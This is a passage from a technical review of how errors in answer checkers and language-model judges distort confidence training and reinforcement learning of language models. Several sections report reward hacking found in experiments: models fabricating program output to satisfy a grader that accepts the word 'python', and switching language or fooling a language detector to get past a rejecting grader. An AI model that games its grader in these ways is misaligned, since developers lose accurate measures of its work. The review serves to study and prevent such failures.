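Gupta and Joshi also cite evidence that false rejections cluster by question. Across eight replies to the same question, checker failures had an intraclass correlation of 0.53, where 0 means the failures are unrelated and 1 means the checker either fails on all eight replies or on none. Some of this clustering may reflect the difficulty of the questions. But if the question helps predict the error, a model can learn to predict the error from the question.

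### Counts on MATH500

Cai and colleagues compare a rule-based checker with a language-model verifier on the 500 problems of MATH500, using answers from Qwen2.5-Math-7B.

| Grader | False rejections | False acceptances |
|---|---|---|
| Rule-based checker | 52 (10.4% of all items) | 0 |
| Language-model verifier | 81 (16.2% of all items) | 168 (33.6% of all items) |

The 10.4 per cent in the first row is the figure quoted earlier from Gupta and Joshi's survey. All these percentages are shares of the 500 items, not the rates a and r, but they set lower limits on those rates if both graders judged the same 500 answers. At least 168 answers must then have been wrong, so at most 332 were right. The checker's r was therefore at least 52/332, or 0.16, and the language model's was at least 81/332, or 0.24. At least 81 answers must have been right, so at most 419 were wrong, and the language model's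 a was at least 168/419, or 0.40.

The language-model verifier made more false acceptances and more false rejections, so replacing a string match with a judge doesn't guarantee fewer false rejections. In one case that Cai and colleagues show, the verifier accepted a reply that contained only a miscopied question and a long row of empty boxes.

### Certifying an error without a judge

All of these rates depend on a person or another grader to decide which answers are right. Xin avoids this in a September 2026 audit by rewriting the reference answer in ways that cannot change its meaning, such as adding a full stop or writing a fraction in unreduced form. If a checker rejects the rewritten answer, the rejection is certainly an error. Xin also tests for false acceptances by checking whether the checker accepts rewrites that do change the meaning, such as adding 1 to a number.

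Xin applied 43 rewriting rules to 4,990 reference answers and collected 307,420 verdicts from four checkers. The references included 2,000 synthetic ones, because sets and intervals made up only 0.1 per cent of the answers in the real collections. The table shows how often each checker accepted rewrites that preserved the meaning. Two rows show results for different settings of math-verify, the library that Damani and colleagues used for mathematics.

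| Checker | Accepted, all references | Accepted, real references only | Largest cause of failures |
|---|---|---|---|
| String clean-up from DeepSeek-Math | 95.2% | 87.8% | Whitespace and punctuation (50%) |
| Text, then numerical, then symbolic comparison | 87.3% | 88.3% | Unreduced fractions (52%) |
| math-verify, LaTeX setting (default) | 79.9% | 84.1% | Whitespace and punctuation (93%) |
| math-verify, plain-expression setting | 53.8% | 57.5% | Whitespace and punctuation (74%) |

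The two settings of math-verify disagreed on 49.9 per cent of the rewrites, so a paper that names the library but not the setting leaves its grader largely unspecified. A developer can prevent most of math-verify's failures by stripping line breaks and final full stops before the comparison.

The checker in the second row never rejected a right answer that it could read, and all its failures were crashes. If the training program gives no reward when the checker crashes, each crash on a right answer becomes a false rejection.

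The differences between the checkers are less certain than the table suggests. Xin scored each checker only on the kinds of rewrite it is supposed to handle, so the percentages come from different sets, ranging from 22,953 to 31,266 rewrites. The top two checkers also change places when the synthetic references are removed, although Xin writes that the order stays the same.

These percentages also do not estimate r for a real model. The plain-expression setting rejected half of the rewrites that changed whitespace or punctuation, but these rejections cause no label errors if the model never makes such changes. On the other hand, the rewriting rules reproduce little of the free wording that caused most false rejections in the Big-Math analysis. The method is best for finding a checker's defects before training, and it needs no human labels or GPUs.

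### Errors in the reference answer

A matcher only checks whether an answer agrees with the reference. If the reference is wrong, a perfect matcher rejects every right answer and accepts a wrong one that repeats the mistake. Better matching can make this worse, because it accepts more ways of writing the wrong answer.

Reference answers can also go out of date. For a question about a country's current prime minister, the reference answer is whoever held the office when someone wrote it. Other questions are ambiguous. The answer to "What is the capital of Georgia?" is Tbilisi for the country and Atlanta for the American state, and a grader whose answer key lists only one will mark the other wrong. The best confidence for "Tbilisi" is then the probability that the question's author meant the country.

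Better matching can fix only some of the errors caused by an incomplete answer key. If the key lists "Mark Twain" but not "Samuel Clemens", a better matcher can accept the missing name because both refer to the same person. But if the question asks for a novel by Mark Twain and the key lists only one, comparing answers with that title can't show that another novel is also correct. Someone has to add the missing answers or remove the question.

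Gupta and Joshi collect several measurements of such errors. In one experiment, researchers deliberately built incorrect labels from model answers that appeared wrong, but 16.4 per cent of those answers were right, because the reference was incomplete or the equivalence check had failed. Annotation errors affected 62 per cent of a sample of questions that ask for a database query. Wrong references affected 11 per cent of the solutions in HumanEval, a set of programming problems, and about 20 per cent of the labels in PRM800K, a collection of graded reasoning steps. Most of these tasks are more complex than short factual questions, so the rates may not apply to trivia sets.

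Rechecked editions exist for some popular test sets, including SimpleQA Verified for short factual questions and MMLU-Redux for multiple choice. Large training sets are seldom rechecked as carefully, but regrading can expose some of their errors. The two language models that regraded Big-Math answers for Xu and colleagues also found three questions with wrong reference answers.

If 4 per cent of the references are wrong at random, an answer that is certain to be right gets a confidence of about 0.96. If the errors are concentrated in questions about current office-holders, the model can learn to state low confidence in up-to-date answers to those questions without changing its confidence on others. A reward for abstention can make the consequences more drastic. A later section covers a case in which training against the answer key of NQ-open, a set of real search queries, led a model to refuse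 every question.

### When to choose string matching

Whether a rule-based checker or a language-model judge is the better choice depends on the task. Cai and colleagues trained four models on mathematics for accuracy, once with each type of grader. Every model had a higher average across six mathematics sets when trained with the rule-based checker. For Qwen2.5-Math-7B, the averages were 41.1 per cent with the checker and 29.6 per cent with the judge.

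Wei and colleagues found the opposite with their reward for abstention. In an appendix, they trained Llama-3.1-8B on CRAG, a set of factual questions with retrieved documents, and replaced their language-model judge with a simple rule-based grader. Their truthfulness score is the percentage of right answers minus the percentage of wrong ones.

| Grader in training | Truthfulness | Wrong answers | Right answers | Abstentions |
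|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rule-based | −3.6 | 3.6% | 0.0% | 96.4% |
| Language-model judge | 37.2 | 19.4% | 56.6% | 24.0% |

The right answers and abstentions in the rule-based row can be calculated from the other two figures. The model almost stopped answering, although training with the judge shows that it could answer more than half of the questions correctly. False rejections are a likely explanation. If a is near zero and r is above 0.5, g never reaches 0.5, the level at which answering becomes better than abstaining, so the model does best to abstain on every question. An r above 0.5 is realistic, given the recall measured on general science questions. False rejections don't explain why the few answers the model still gave were all wrong.

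The same grader does less harm to a model trained to state a numerical confidence than to one trained to abstain. The first model would still answer the questions, though with too low a confidence, which a developer could later rescale, whereas a model that abstains gives no answer.

String matching therefore suits questions whose answers have essentially one written form: multiple-choice letters, whole numbers, and dates in a fixed format. Short names also work if the list of aliases is good. It works poorly for phrases, explanations, lists, intervals, and quantities with units, unless the checker has rules for them that the developer has tested. A training set that mixes the two groups can distort the ranking even if the average r is low.

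When the matcher is strict and the reference answers are correct, the trained confidence is mostly too low. This is safer than overconfidence if a wrong answer does more harm than a needless check. A looser rule, such as accepting any answer that contains the reference, can make the confidence too high instead.

Restricting training to questions whose answers are easy to match also has a drawback. Xu and colleagues found that models trained for accuracy on easily verifiable answers did poorly on questions whose answers are hard to verify. A developer who trains confidence only on whole numbers and single names should therefore test the model's confidence on longer answers before relying on it there.

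## Errors of language-model judges

A language-model judge can recognize "Samuel Clemens" and "Mark Twain" as the same person, so it avoids many of the false rejections that string matching makes when wording differs. Its errors depend instead on the judge model's knowledge, the information in its prompt and the strictness of its grading standard.

### Comparing with a reference and judging without one

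In their grading prompt, Kapoor and colleagues give the judge the question, the correct answer and a student's answer, and ask whether the two answers are equivalent. The judge only has to compare two texts, which it can often do for questions it could not answer itself. Without the correct answer in the prompt, it would have to decide from its own knowledge whether the student is right.

Checking an answer is sometimes easier than finding it, as when a judge substitutes a proposed root into an equation. Most factual questions can't be checked this way. If a model answers that Randy Newman composed "Glad to Be Unhappy", a judge that lacks this information can only assess whether the answer is plausible, and a trained model's wrong answers usually are.

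On such questions, a reference-free judge in effect compares the answer with the one it would have given. It seldom errs when its own answer is right, but when its own answer is wrong, it rejects right answers and accepts any that repeat its mistake. The judge's gaps in knowledge probably overlap with the trained model's, so its verdicts are least reliable on the questions where a good confidence estimate matters most.

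Source documents can help a judge in the same way as a reference answer. In an example from *The Anatomy of a Blind Spot* (Kumar, Pothuneedi and Bandak, 2026), an assistant replied that its three retrieved passages did not settle the average cost of adding a second floor to a house, although one of them gave a range of $100 to $300 per square foot. A judge that saw only the reply found no error in three separate runs, but it flagged the reply when it also saw the passages.

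The same paper tested three judges on LLM-AggreFact, a collection of claims paired with source documents. It reports balanced accuracy, the average of the share of faulty claims a judge flags and the share of sound claims it passes. The judges scored between 0.565 and 0.587 without the source documents and between 0.775 and 0.795 with them. Access to the source made a much larger difference than the choice of judge, even though the judges' prices differed by a factor of 10 or more.

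Balanced accuracy equals 1 − (a + r)/2, so these scores give the slope, 1 − a − r, of the line that maps an answer's probability of being true to its probability of being accepted. The slope was 0.13 to 0.17 without the source and 0.55 to 0.59 with it. With a slope of 0.15, the best confidences for an answer with p = 0.95 and one with p = 0.10 differ by only 0.13. A model trained with such a judge would score best by stating almost the same confidence for every answer.

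### How much a judge depends on knowing the answer

*No Free Labels* (Krumdick, Lovering and colleagues, 2025) measured this dependence directly. Financial professionals wrote 160 questions with full reference answers, spending about an hour on each. Krumdick and colleagues added 40 mathematics and reasoning questions from MT-Bench, an existing test set. Six models answered all 200 questions. Three people graded each of the 1,200 answers, with instructions to fail an answer if any part was wrong. The analysis left out the 14 per cent of answers on which the graders reached no clear verdict.

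Five of the six models then acted as judges. Each graded the answers without a reference, with its own answer as the reference, and with the expert's reference. Because people had also graded the judges' own answers, Krumdick and colleagues could separate the questions a judge had answered correctly from those it got wrong. The table shows agreement with the human graders as Cohen's kappa, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for the agreement expected by chance.

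| Judge | Judge had answered correctly: no reference | Expert reference | Judge had answered wrongly: no reference | Own answer as reference | Expert reference |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.46 | 0.59 | 0.16 | 0.13 | 0.81 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.61 | 0.73 | 0.13 | 0.23 | 0.69 |
| Phi-4 | 0.48 | 0.67 | 0.03 | 0.02 | 0.56 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.31 | 0.54 | 0.08 | 0.21 | 0.56 |
| Yi 1.5 34B | 0.23 | 0.43 | 0.18 | 0.14 | 0.65 |

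On questions the judge had got wrong, its verdicts without a reference were little better than chance. The expert's reference raised kappa to between 0.56 and 0.81. Qwen2.5-7B with a reference agreed with people more than GPT-4o did without one, on both groups of questions. (Kappa also depends on the share of right answers in a group, so the two halves of the table are not strictly comparable.)

These judges date from 2024 or early 2025, and current models would answer more of the questions correctly. Reference-free judges would therefore be reliable on more questions, but this doesn't help a developer if the model being trained is about as capable as the judge and the training questions are hard for both.

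The reference also has to be right. On the questions that GPT-4o had answered correctly, average kappa was 0.69 with the expert's reference, 0.61 with GPT-4o's own verified answer and 0.46 with no reference. With a reference that people had edited to be wrong, it fell to 0.21. A model can therefore write the references, but a person has to check them, because 15 of the 40 references that GPT-4 wrote for the MT-Bench questions were wrong or reached the right answer by invalid reasoning.

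A correct reference can still mislead a judge when many different answers are acceptable. In tests by Kumar and colleagues on news summaries, one judge's balanced accuracy was 0.565 with no supporting material and 0.552 with only a reference summary. Giving the judge the original article raised its precision, but adding the reference summary removed 82 per cent of that gain. A reference did help on questions with a single answer.

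### When the judge disagrees with the reference

A judge might not grade by the reference answer it is given. In *Judging Against the Reference*, Lee, Hwang and colleagues (2026) replaced the correct references in four question sets with wrong ones and asked thirteen judges to grade by the reference provided. Each question had one candidate answer that matched the original reference and another that matched the replacement. A judge that follows the reference accepts whichever candidate matches it and rejects the other.

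Some replacements were random answers of the same type, so a question about a goalkeeper might get the name of someone who never played football. Others were plausible wrong answers written by GPT-5. The table shows the accuracy of six of the judges on SciQ, a set of science questions, where a judge that rejected everything would score 50 per cent.

| Judge | Random replacement: before | After | Plausible replacement: before | After |
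|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-72B | 92.7% | 35.1% | 84.7% | 69.1% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 96.0% | 36.2% | 92.0% | 78.8% |
| Qwen3-30B | 98.6% | 49.3% | 91.7% | 72.6% |
| GPT-4o | 98.5% | 49.8% | 99.1% | 77.1% |
| Qwen3-30B, reasoning version | 99.0% | 85.2% | 99.2% | 95.7% |
| GPT-5 | 97.6% | 95.3% | 99.4% | 98.1% |

The judges' most common error was rejecting an answer that matched the replacement reference. They could do the comparison, since their accuracy hardly changed when the replacement was the answer they would have given. They failed when the reference conflicted with that answer.

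Lee and colleagues conclude that more capable judges have the same weakness, but their results support this for larger models, not for reasoning models. GPT-5 never lost more than 2.8 percentage points on any of the four sets, and the reasoning version of Qwen3-30B lost far less than the ordinary version. A recent reasoning model used as the judge should therefore have a much smaller problem than GPT-4o had.

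When a judge prefers its own answer to the reference, the effect on the labels depends on which is right. If only the reference is right, the judge rejects right answers, and the trained model learns to state low confidence in them. If only the judge's answer is right, ignoring the reference corrects the label. Krumdick and colleagues saw judges overrule wrong references in this way. Suppose 5 per cent of the references and 15 per cent of the judge's own answers are wrong, and the errors are independent. A judge that always preferred its own answer would then make more than three labels wrong for every one it corrected.

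In a related test, Metales and Grabenheinrich (2026, *Surprise Alone Learns Lies*) gave judges sources instead of reference answers and had them decide which factual claims a model should learn. Phi-4 accepted 99 per cent of true claims about invented people when a source supported them. It accepted only 30 per cent of claims that changed a well-known fact, although a source supported those too and the prompt told the judge to treat the source as correct. For Llama 3.2 3B, a smaller judge, the figures were 65 and 40 per cent.

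The conflicts in both studies are artificial. The changed facts were false, so a judge with sound knowledge had good reason to doubt them. Real conflicts arise most obviously when facts have changed since the judge was trained. The results of Lee and colleagues are mildly reassuring about this case. The drop was small on questions whose answers change quickly, perhaps because the judges' own answers to them were less certain.

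Better instructions helped only in part. With GPT-4o as the judge on NQ-Open's search queries, random replacements lowered accuracy by 37.3 points under the standard prompt and 22.5 under a more direct instruction to follow the reference. Asking the judge to reason step by step increased the drop to 40.3 points for random replacements, but reduced it from 13.0 to 8.1 points for plausible ones. Real disagreements over a reference probably resemble the plausible replacements more than the random ones, so asking for reasoning is likely to help in practice.

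### Leniency and strictness

A judge labels an answer "correct" or "incorrect" according to a threshold. A developer can set the threshold explicitly by accepting answers only when the probability the judge assigns to "correct" is above a cut-off. The prompt also changes the threshold, for instance when it instructs the judge to fail any answer that contains a mistake.

Moving the threshold reduces one kind of error but increases the other. Suppose a judge scores each answer, and the scores of right and wrong answers follow bell curves of equal width whose centres are two standard deviations apart. The table shows a threshold halfway between the centres and two others, half a standard deviation to either side of it.

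| Threshold | False acceptance rate a | False rejection rate r | Best confidence at p = 0.10 | Best confidence at p = 0.95 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 0.31 | 0.07 | 0.37 | 0.90 |
| Middle | 0.16 | 0.16 | 0.23 | 0.81 |
| High | 0.07 | 0.31 | 0.13 | 0.66 |

As with the strict and lenient graders earlier, no threshold gives accurate confidence at both ends.

Real judges err in either direction. *Beyond Case Law* (2026), which tests models on questions about statutes, compares its judge's verdicts on GPT-4o's answers with those of two human graders who had the official answers. The judge agreed with the graders on 88.3 per cent of the answers, wrongly rejected 10.8 per cent and wrongly accepted 0.9 per cent. The graders counted 72.0 per cent of the answers as right, so r was 0.15 and a was 0.03. Many of the rejected answers were probably consistent with the facts but less specific than the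 official answer. A model trained with this judge could learn to state lower confidence in less specific answers, even when they are acceptable.

*LLM Judges Can Be Too Generous When There Is No Reference Answer* (Kranti and Vajjala, 2026) bases the conclusion in its title on experiments in three languages. The judges in the study by Metales and Grabenheinrich were too strict. When given no source, Phi-4 and Llama 3.2 3B accepted none of the true claims about invented people and at most 0.5 per cent of the false ones. With a near zero and r equal to 1, the best confidence is close to zero for every such claim.

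The difference may come from the kind of text being judged. A judge has no reason to accept a bare claim about an unknown person, but a complete, fluent answer to a question can pass because it has no obvious flaw. Confidence training uses text more like the second kind, so judges there are probably more likely to be too lenient than too strict. Developers can't rely on this guess, though, because a different prompt might reverse the direction of the error.

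### Length and surface form

Language-model judges that rate the quality of answers tend to prefer longer ones, and Lee and colleagues list this among their known biases. The size of the effect is less clear when the judge only decides whether an answer is correct. If the bias exists there too, judges accept long wrong answers more often than short ones. Suppose a judge accepts 10 per cent of short wrong answers and 25 per cent of long ones, and rejects 10 per cent of right answers of either length. An answer with p = 0.30 then gets a confidence of 0.34 if it is short and 0.445 if it is long.

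A strict prompt can instead lead a judge to reject correct answers. Kapoor and colleagues' prompt requires an answer to be "correct and specific but not overcomplete", so that a student can't pass by listing several guesses. A judge may also apply this rule to a correct answer that includes harmless extra detail.

Longer answers can also deserve lower confidence. If an answer makes five independent statements, each with a 95 per cent chance of being right, all five are right only 77 per cent of the time. A judge that rejects long answers more often is therefore not necessarily biased. Showing a bias requires comparing long and short answers that people have graded as equally correct.

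Noisy text can create a similar false impression. In *When Noise Fabricates Bias*, Ryu, Lee and colleagues (2026) studied judges that decide whether a passage leans towards a social stereotype. They added typos, slang and broken punctuation to 3,822 passages without changing their meaning. At a realistic level of noise, the mixture of all three changed 12.3 per cent of Llama-3.1-8B's verdicts but only 2.1 per cent of GPT-5.4's. Changes from neutral to biased outnumbered the reverse by up to 120 to 1.

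These verdicts concern bias in the text, so the numbers don't apply to verdicts on correctness, but a similar caution does. If a judge seems to treat one group of answers unfairly, and that group contains more typos or slang, the typos or slang may be the cause. Grading a cleaned-up copy of the same answers would show whether they are.

### Preference for its own answers

Krumdick and colleagues found that judges on average accepted their own wrong answers more often than other models' wrong answers, with every kind of reference tested. The gap was largest when a judge had no reference or used its own answer as the reference, and smallest with the expert's reference. A developer who has a model grade its own answers will therefore mark more wrong answers as correct, which raises the trained confidence above the model's actual accuracy.

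Researchers call this self-preference, but on factual questions part of it can occur without the judge favoring its own text. A model that has learned that Randy Newman wrote the song will give that answer as a student and accept it as a judge. Judges without a reference answer had kappas between 0.03 and 0.18 on questions they had answered incorrectly, which shows how little they can correct themselves.

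Choosing a judge from another developer only partly solves the problem. According to *Screening LLM Judges Without Ground Truth* (2026), later work linked self-preference to the judge's familiarity with a text, not only to which model family wrote it. Models from different developers also make many of the same factual mistakes.

### Errors that models share

*Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (Rao and Callison-Burch, 2026) cites two studies of shared errors. Kim and colleagues (2025) compared more than 350 models and found that the larger and more accurate ones made highly correlated errors, even across developers. Goel and colleagues (2025) found that models' mistakes become more alike as the models become more capable. A stronger judge makes fewer mistakes, but a larger share of them may therefore match the mistakes of a strong model trained on its labels.

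Rao and Callison-Burch looked for the same pattern among judges. They compared Jev, a classifier that returns a probability for each permitted verdict without writing any text, with three 2026 language-model judges from OpenAI, Google and DeepSeek. Despite the different designs, on the verdicts where Jev was most confident and wrong, 96.0 per cent of the language models' verdicts repeated its error, compared with 50.3 per cent if the errors had been independent. For a second classifier, Perplexity's Decider, the figures were 86.5 and 47.9 per cent. More expensive models from the same three developers also repeated these errors.

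Most of the study's data are quality ratings on ordered scales, and on most of those scales Jev and the language models gave lower ratings than people did. This shared tendency could account for some of the repetition. The percentages are therefore better evidence of similarity between judges than of how often they share a factual error.

A judge accepts more wrong answers when it makes the same mistakes as the model it grades. Suppose a model gets 40 of 100 questions wrong and the judge has no reference answers. The judge has the right answer to 25 of the 40 and rejects the model's answers to those. It is wrong about the other 15, and on 10 of them it has the same wrong answer as the model, so it accepts those 10 and the false acceptance rate, a, is 0.25. If the mistakes were unrelated and each question had ten equally likely wrong answers, the judge would accept only one or two of the 15,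 and a would be about 0.04. The false acceptance rate therefore depends on which model's answers the judge is grading.

The judge almost always accepts the answer on the 10 shared mistakes. Under the RLCR reward of Damani and colleagues, an accepted wrong answer earns 1 if the model states a confidence of 1.0, and 0.19 if it states 0.10. Training therefore rewards high confidence in the misconception, when a reader would need the model to express doubt. If the model can't distinguish these answers from its other wrong ones, the confidence that earns the most reward across all 40 wrong answers rises to 0.25.

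A misconception shared by the model and the judge is hard to notice during training. The model gives the same wrong answer each time it is sampled, the judge accepts it, and a second judge with the same misconception would accept it too. A jury of judges helps only against errors that its members don't share, and a later section describes a jury that failed in training. A correct reference answer gives the judge information that both models lacked.

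### How well judges agree with people

Despite these errors, a judge given a reference answer usually agrees with people better than string matching does. In an early comparison, Kapoor and colleagues took questions from five subjects of MMLU, a multiple-choice test, removed the options and had Llama-2 13B answer in its own words. Some of the authors graded the answers by hand. The table shows the difference, in percentage points, between the model's accuracy under each automatic grader and its accuracy under hand grading.

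| Subject | GPT-4 | GPT-3.5 Turbo | Reference appears in the answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| World religions | 1.8 | 6.4 | 21.6 |
| Philosophy | 14.5 | 2.3 | 22.8 |
| Anatomy | 1.5 | 14.8 | 13.3 |
| Chemistry | 1.0 | 5.4 | 13.8 |
| Mathematics | 3.7 | 14.8 | 12.4 |
| Average | 4.5 | 8.7 | 16.8 |

The judges did better than string matching on average, but GPT-3.5 Turbo did worse in anatomy and mathematics. Kapoor and colleagues still chose it for their training labels because it was cheaper. Some errors also don't show up in the comparison, because false acceptances and false rejections cancel out in the overall accuracy. A judge that wrongly accepts 10 answers out of 100 and wrongly rejects 10 others gives the same overall accuracy as human graders.

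Later studies count agreement answer by answer. Krumdick and colleagues tested whether graders could pick the right answer from a pair. Even the weakest judge given an expert's reference answer beat the best alternative, and the alternatives included several measures of word overlap. Without a reference, some judges did no better than word overlap. The 88.3 per cent agreement for the judge in *Beyond Case Law* corresponds to a kappa of 0.74, while the two human graders agreed with each other at a kappa of 0.88.

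Current judges still make many errors on harder material. Rao and Callison-Burch had their three language models decide whether chemistry answers and health advice met individual criteria. The models' verdicts matched human labels 76 to 79 per cent of the time in chemistry and 70 to 80 per cent in health. All three are among their makers' cheaper models, the kind a developer would probably use to grade a whole training run.

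A judge with high overall agreement can still make the harmful errors described above. If it correctly grades the 90 per cent of questions that are easy but shares the model's mistakes on the rest, the model learns the wrong confidence on the hard questions despite the high agreement.

### Choosing a judge, a threshold and a prompt

The most valuable choice is to give the judge a checked reference answer. This takes human time, but for questions with one right answer it improves agreement more than using a larger judge does. Papers should report whether the judge had a checked reference, because the results above suggest that this matters more than which model is the judge. Li and colleagues do not report it for their GPT-4o judge.

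If a question has no single right answer, a source document helps the judge more than one example of a good answer does. The judge may not need the whole document. In tests by Kumar and colleagues, a judge given only the most relevant 11 per cent of the source still found 98 per cent of the errors that it found with the full text. If a developer has neither a reference answer nor a source, it is sensible to limit training to subjects in which the judge correctly answers nearly all of a set of test questions.

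Small judges are cheaper to run, which matters when a pass over 20,000 questions with eight replies each requires 160,000 verdicts. With a good reference, Qwen2.5-7B reached a kappa of about 0.55, which may be enough for simple factual answers. Reasoning models are better at following a reference that contradicts their own answer, but Lee and colleagues found no such benefit from size alone. *Screening LLM Judges Without Ground Truth* cites a study in which only the largest judges agreed well with people. It cites another in which two small judges gave highly repeatable ratings that correlated only weakly with human ones, so a judge's consistency is not evidence that its verdicts are right.

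The best setting for the judge's threshold depends on the purpose of the training. If the model should abstain when the probability of truth is below one half, the developer should aim for equal error rates (a = r), which keep the abstention threshold at one half. If the model states a number that the developer plans to rescale later, the lowest sum a + r is better because it gives the steepest line. If overconfidence would do serious harm, a higher judge threshold is safer, though it causes more needless doubt. Developers who save the judge's probabilities along with its verdicts can change the threshold later without regrading.

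The prompt should state how precise a number must be to count as correct, whether a less specific answer passes, and how to grade extra guesses. Kumar and colleagues found that stating the requirements reduced false alarms by 3.59 per error-free answer, more than any other addition. If someone has checked the reference answers, the prompt should also tell the judge to defer to them. The judge should see only the extracted answer, without the stated confidence, because judges tend to mark down hedged answers.

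Judges that are allowed to reply "undecided" do so too seldom for the option to reliably remove doubtful labels. In *Cherry-pick Override* (2026), judges listed the evidence for and against a claim and then gave a verdict. On claims with conflicting evidence, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Terra took a side 27 times, and in 18 of those cases it had already listed evidence against that side. Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 5 had done the same in 23 of the 33 cases where it took a side. Developers who want to find doubtful labels will do better to have a person review the cases where the judge and the reference disagree.

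## How reinforcement learning moves answers towards the grader's mistakes

A grader's error rates depend on the answers it grades. In supervised training, a developer collects the answers once, and the model learns what confidence to state for each. If the grader wrongly rejects 10 per cent of the right answers in that set, that rate stays the same throughout training. In reinforcement learning, the model writes new answers at every step, and training makes the rewarded ones more common. The grader's rules don't change, but its error rates can, because the model learns to write more of the wrong answers that the grader accepts and fewer of the right answers that it rejects.

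### The most acceptable answer earns the most

If the grader accepts an answer with probability g and the model states confidence q, the expected RLCR reward is g² − (q − g)², which reaches its maximum of g² when q = g. Damani and colleagues prove that this reward favours the answer most likely to be correct. Their proof holds for any yes-or-no correctness signal, including the verdicts of a grader that makes mistakes, so with such a grader the reward favours the answer most likely to be accepted.

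The table compares two answers to the same question. Answer A is probably right, but the grader rejects half of the right answers in its form. Answer B is probably wrong, but the grader accepts 40 per cent of the wrong answers in its form.

| | Answer A | Answer B |
|---|---|---|
| Truth probability p | 0.60 | 0.20 |
| False acceptance rate a | 0 | 0.40 |
| False rejection rate r | 0.50 | 0 |
| Acceptance probability g | 0.30 | 0.52 |
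| Best average reward (g²) | 0.09 | 0.27 |
| Best average reward with a perfect grader (p²) | 0.36 | 0.04 |

The model gets the most reward by giving answer B and stating 52 per cent confidence. Supervised training on answer A would have kept that answer but made the model underconfident, because it would have learned to state 30 per cent confidence in an answer that is right 60 per cent of the time. Reinforcement learning instead makes the model switch to answer B, which is right 20 per cent of the time, and makes it overconfident.

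An accuracy-only reward would also favour B, by 0.22. Under RLCR, the size of B's advantage depends on the confidence the model states. The expected reward above equals 2qg − q², so if the model states 0.9 for both answers, B leads by 1.8 × 0.22, or 0.40. Once the model states the best confidence for each, the lead shrinks to 0.18. The pressure to switch is therefore greatest early in training, when models are usually overconfident. (Dividing rewards by their spread within the group would offset much of this difference, but Damani and colleagues leave that step out.)

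The model can also keep answer A but reword it. If it finds a wording that the grader always accepts when the answer is right, A earns 0.36 and beats B. For example, a string match that rejects "The capital of France is Paris" trains the model to write "Paris", which is harmless. False rejections push the model towards a worse answer only when it can't find an accepted wording for the better one.

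Training finds the answer that earns the most reward in some cases but not in others. Damani and colleagues took a model that had reached 63 per cent accuracy on HotpotQA and trained it further with the Brier term alone, which gives its highest reward to a zero-confidence answer that is sure to be wrong. The model learned to write empty or trivial answers, and its accuracy fell to zero. In another test, models guessed the next draw from five options, and the prompt allowed them to answer −1 with zero confidence if unsure. Under a correctness reward combined with the logarithmic score, the model gave −1 almost every time. That reward has the same weakness on HotpotQA, but the model kept answering and reached 59.5 per cent accuracy.

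A developer can keep the confidence reward from changing the answers by applying it only to the text after the answer. Damani and colleagues tried this on a model already trained for accuracy. Its accuracy stayed at 62.0 per cent, but its confidence scores were worse than RLCR's, with an AUROC of 0.53 against 0.69 and an ECE of 0.08 against 0.03. The separation also didn't protect the answers from the grader's mistakes, because the earlier accuracy training had already used the grader's verdicts.

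Other confidence rewards also depend on the grader's verdicts. *Aligning Language Models with Selective Prediction* (Luo, Wu and colleagues, 2026) ranks all the replies in a batch by stated confidence and gives higher-ranked replies a larger weight. A reply's reward is plus its weight if the grader accepts it and minus its weight if not. The average reward is the weight times 2g − 1, so any answer with g above one half does best at the top of the ranking. The model would again choose answer B, but would now state the highest confidence it could.

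In the paper's tests on HotpotQA, this reward produced a better ranking of answers than RLCR. The most confident 10 per cent of answers were 66.0 per cent accurate, against 53.5 per cent for RLCR, although the ECE was worse, at 0.24 against 0.05. Ranking answers by how likely the grader is to accept them is only useful to a reader if the answers it accepts tend to be correct.

### The pattern of errors matters more than the rate

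In *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*, Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026) tested how accuracy changes when a grader errs in a pattern that a model can learn. They trained two small models, Qwen3-1.7B-Base and OLMo3-7B, on sums such as 332.419 − 993.538 + 740.756. A program can check these sums exactly, so the researchers could add chosen errors to the verdicts and still track the true accuracy. Training ran for up to 500 steps, with four replies to each of 64 new questions per step.

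They designed four patterns of systematic error:

- rejecting right answers because of their mathematical formatting;
- rejecting right answers written in English;
- accepting wrong answers that are close to the right number;
- accepting any answer that contains a chosen word.

For comparison, they also flipped verdicts at random. The table shows the share of right answers on 500 new questions after training. It omits the English-language pattern because the paper shows only training curves for it.

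| Grader's error in training | Qwen3-1.7B | OLMo3-7B |
|---|---|---|
| None | 85.6% | 93.5% |
| Accepts a random 50% of wrong answers | 82.2% | 87.4% |
| Rejects a random 50% of right answers | 84.1% | 80.0% |
| Rejects right answers that use a common formula marker | 85.2% | 93.0% |
| Rejects right answers that lack the marker | 85.1% | 84.6% |
| Accepts wrong answers within 10% of the right number | 69.2% | 54.3% |
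| Accepts any answer containing "Certainly" | 64.3% | 54.3% |
| Accepts any answer containing "python" | 0.6% | 2.0% |

Accepting a random half of wrong answers lowered accuracy by 3 to 6 percentage points. Accepting only wrong answers that were close to the right number lowered it by 16 points for Qwen and 39 for OLMo. Within about 50 training steps, almost every reply was either right or close enough to be accepted. The rewards within each group were then nearly equal, so they provided little training signal towards more exact answers.

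Systematic false rejections did much less damage, because the models learned to avoid them. The grader that rejected right answers in English rejected nearly all right answers at first. Qwen then switched to Chinese, OLMo learned to write text that the language detector misclassified, and both improved at the sums. Egashira and colleagues describe the effect of false rejections as a delay, but in two of the cases above OLMo was still behind at the end of training, by 13.5 points after random rejections and by 8.9 points when it had to learn to use the marker.

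The two chosen words had different effects because the models used them in different kinds of reply. The models added "Certainly" to ordinary worked solutions, which were mostly right, but with "python" they wrote something that looked like a program and made up its output. The collapse could happen even if the grader accepted very few wrong answers at the start.

To test this explanation, Egashira and colleagues repeated the experiment with about 60 three-word phrases. For each phrase, they compared how often the untrained model's replies to the same questions were right with and without the phrase. They call this measure the conditional advantage, and it is positive when replies with the phrase were right more often. The table shows four of the phrases.

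| Phrase that the grader accepts | Share of replies before training | Conditional advantage | Final accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| "to the result" | 12.1% | 0.27 | 68% |
| "reason step by" | 12.8% | −0.13 | 2% |
| "add the first" | 5.1% | 0.21 | 72% |
| "let me verify" | 5.9% | −0.14 | 89% |

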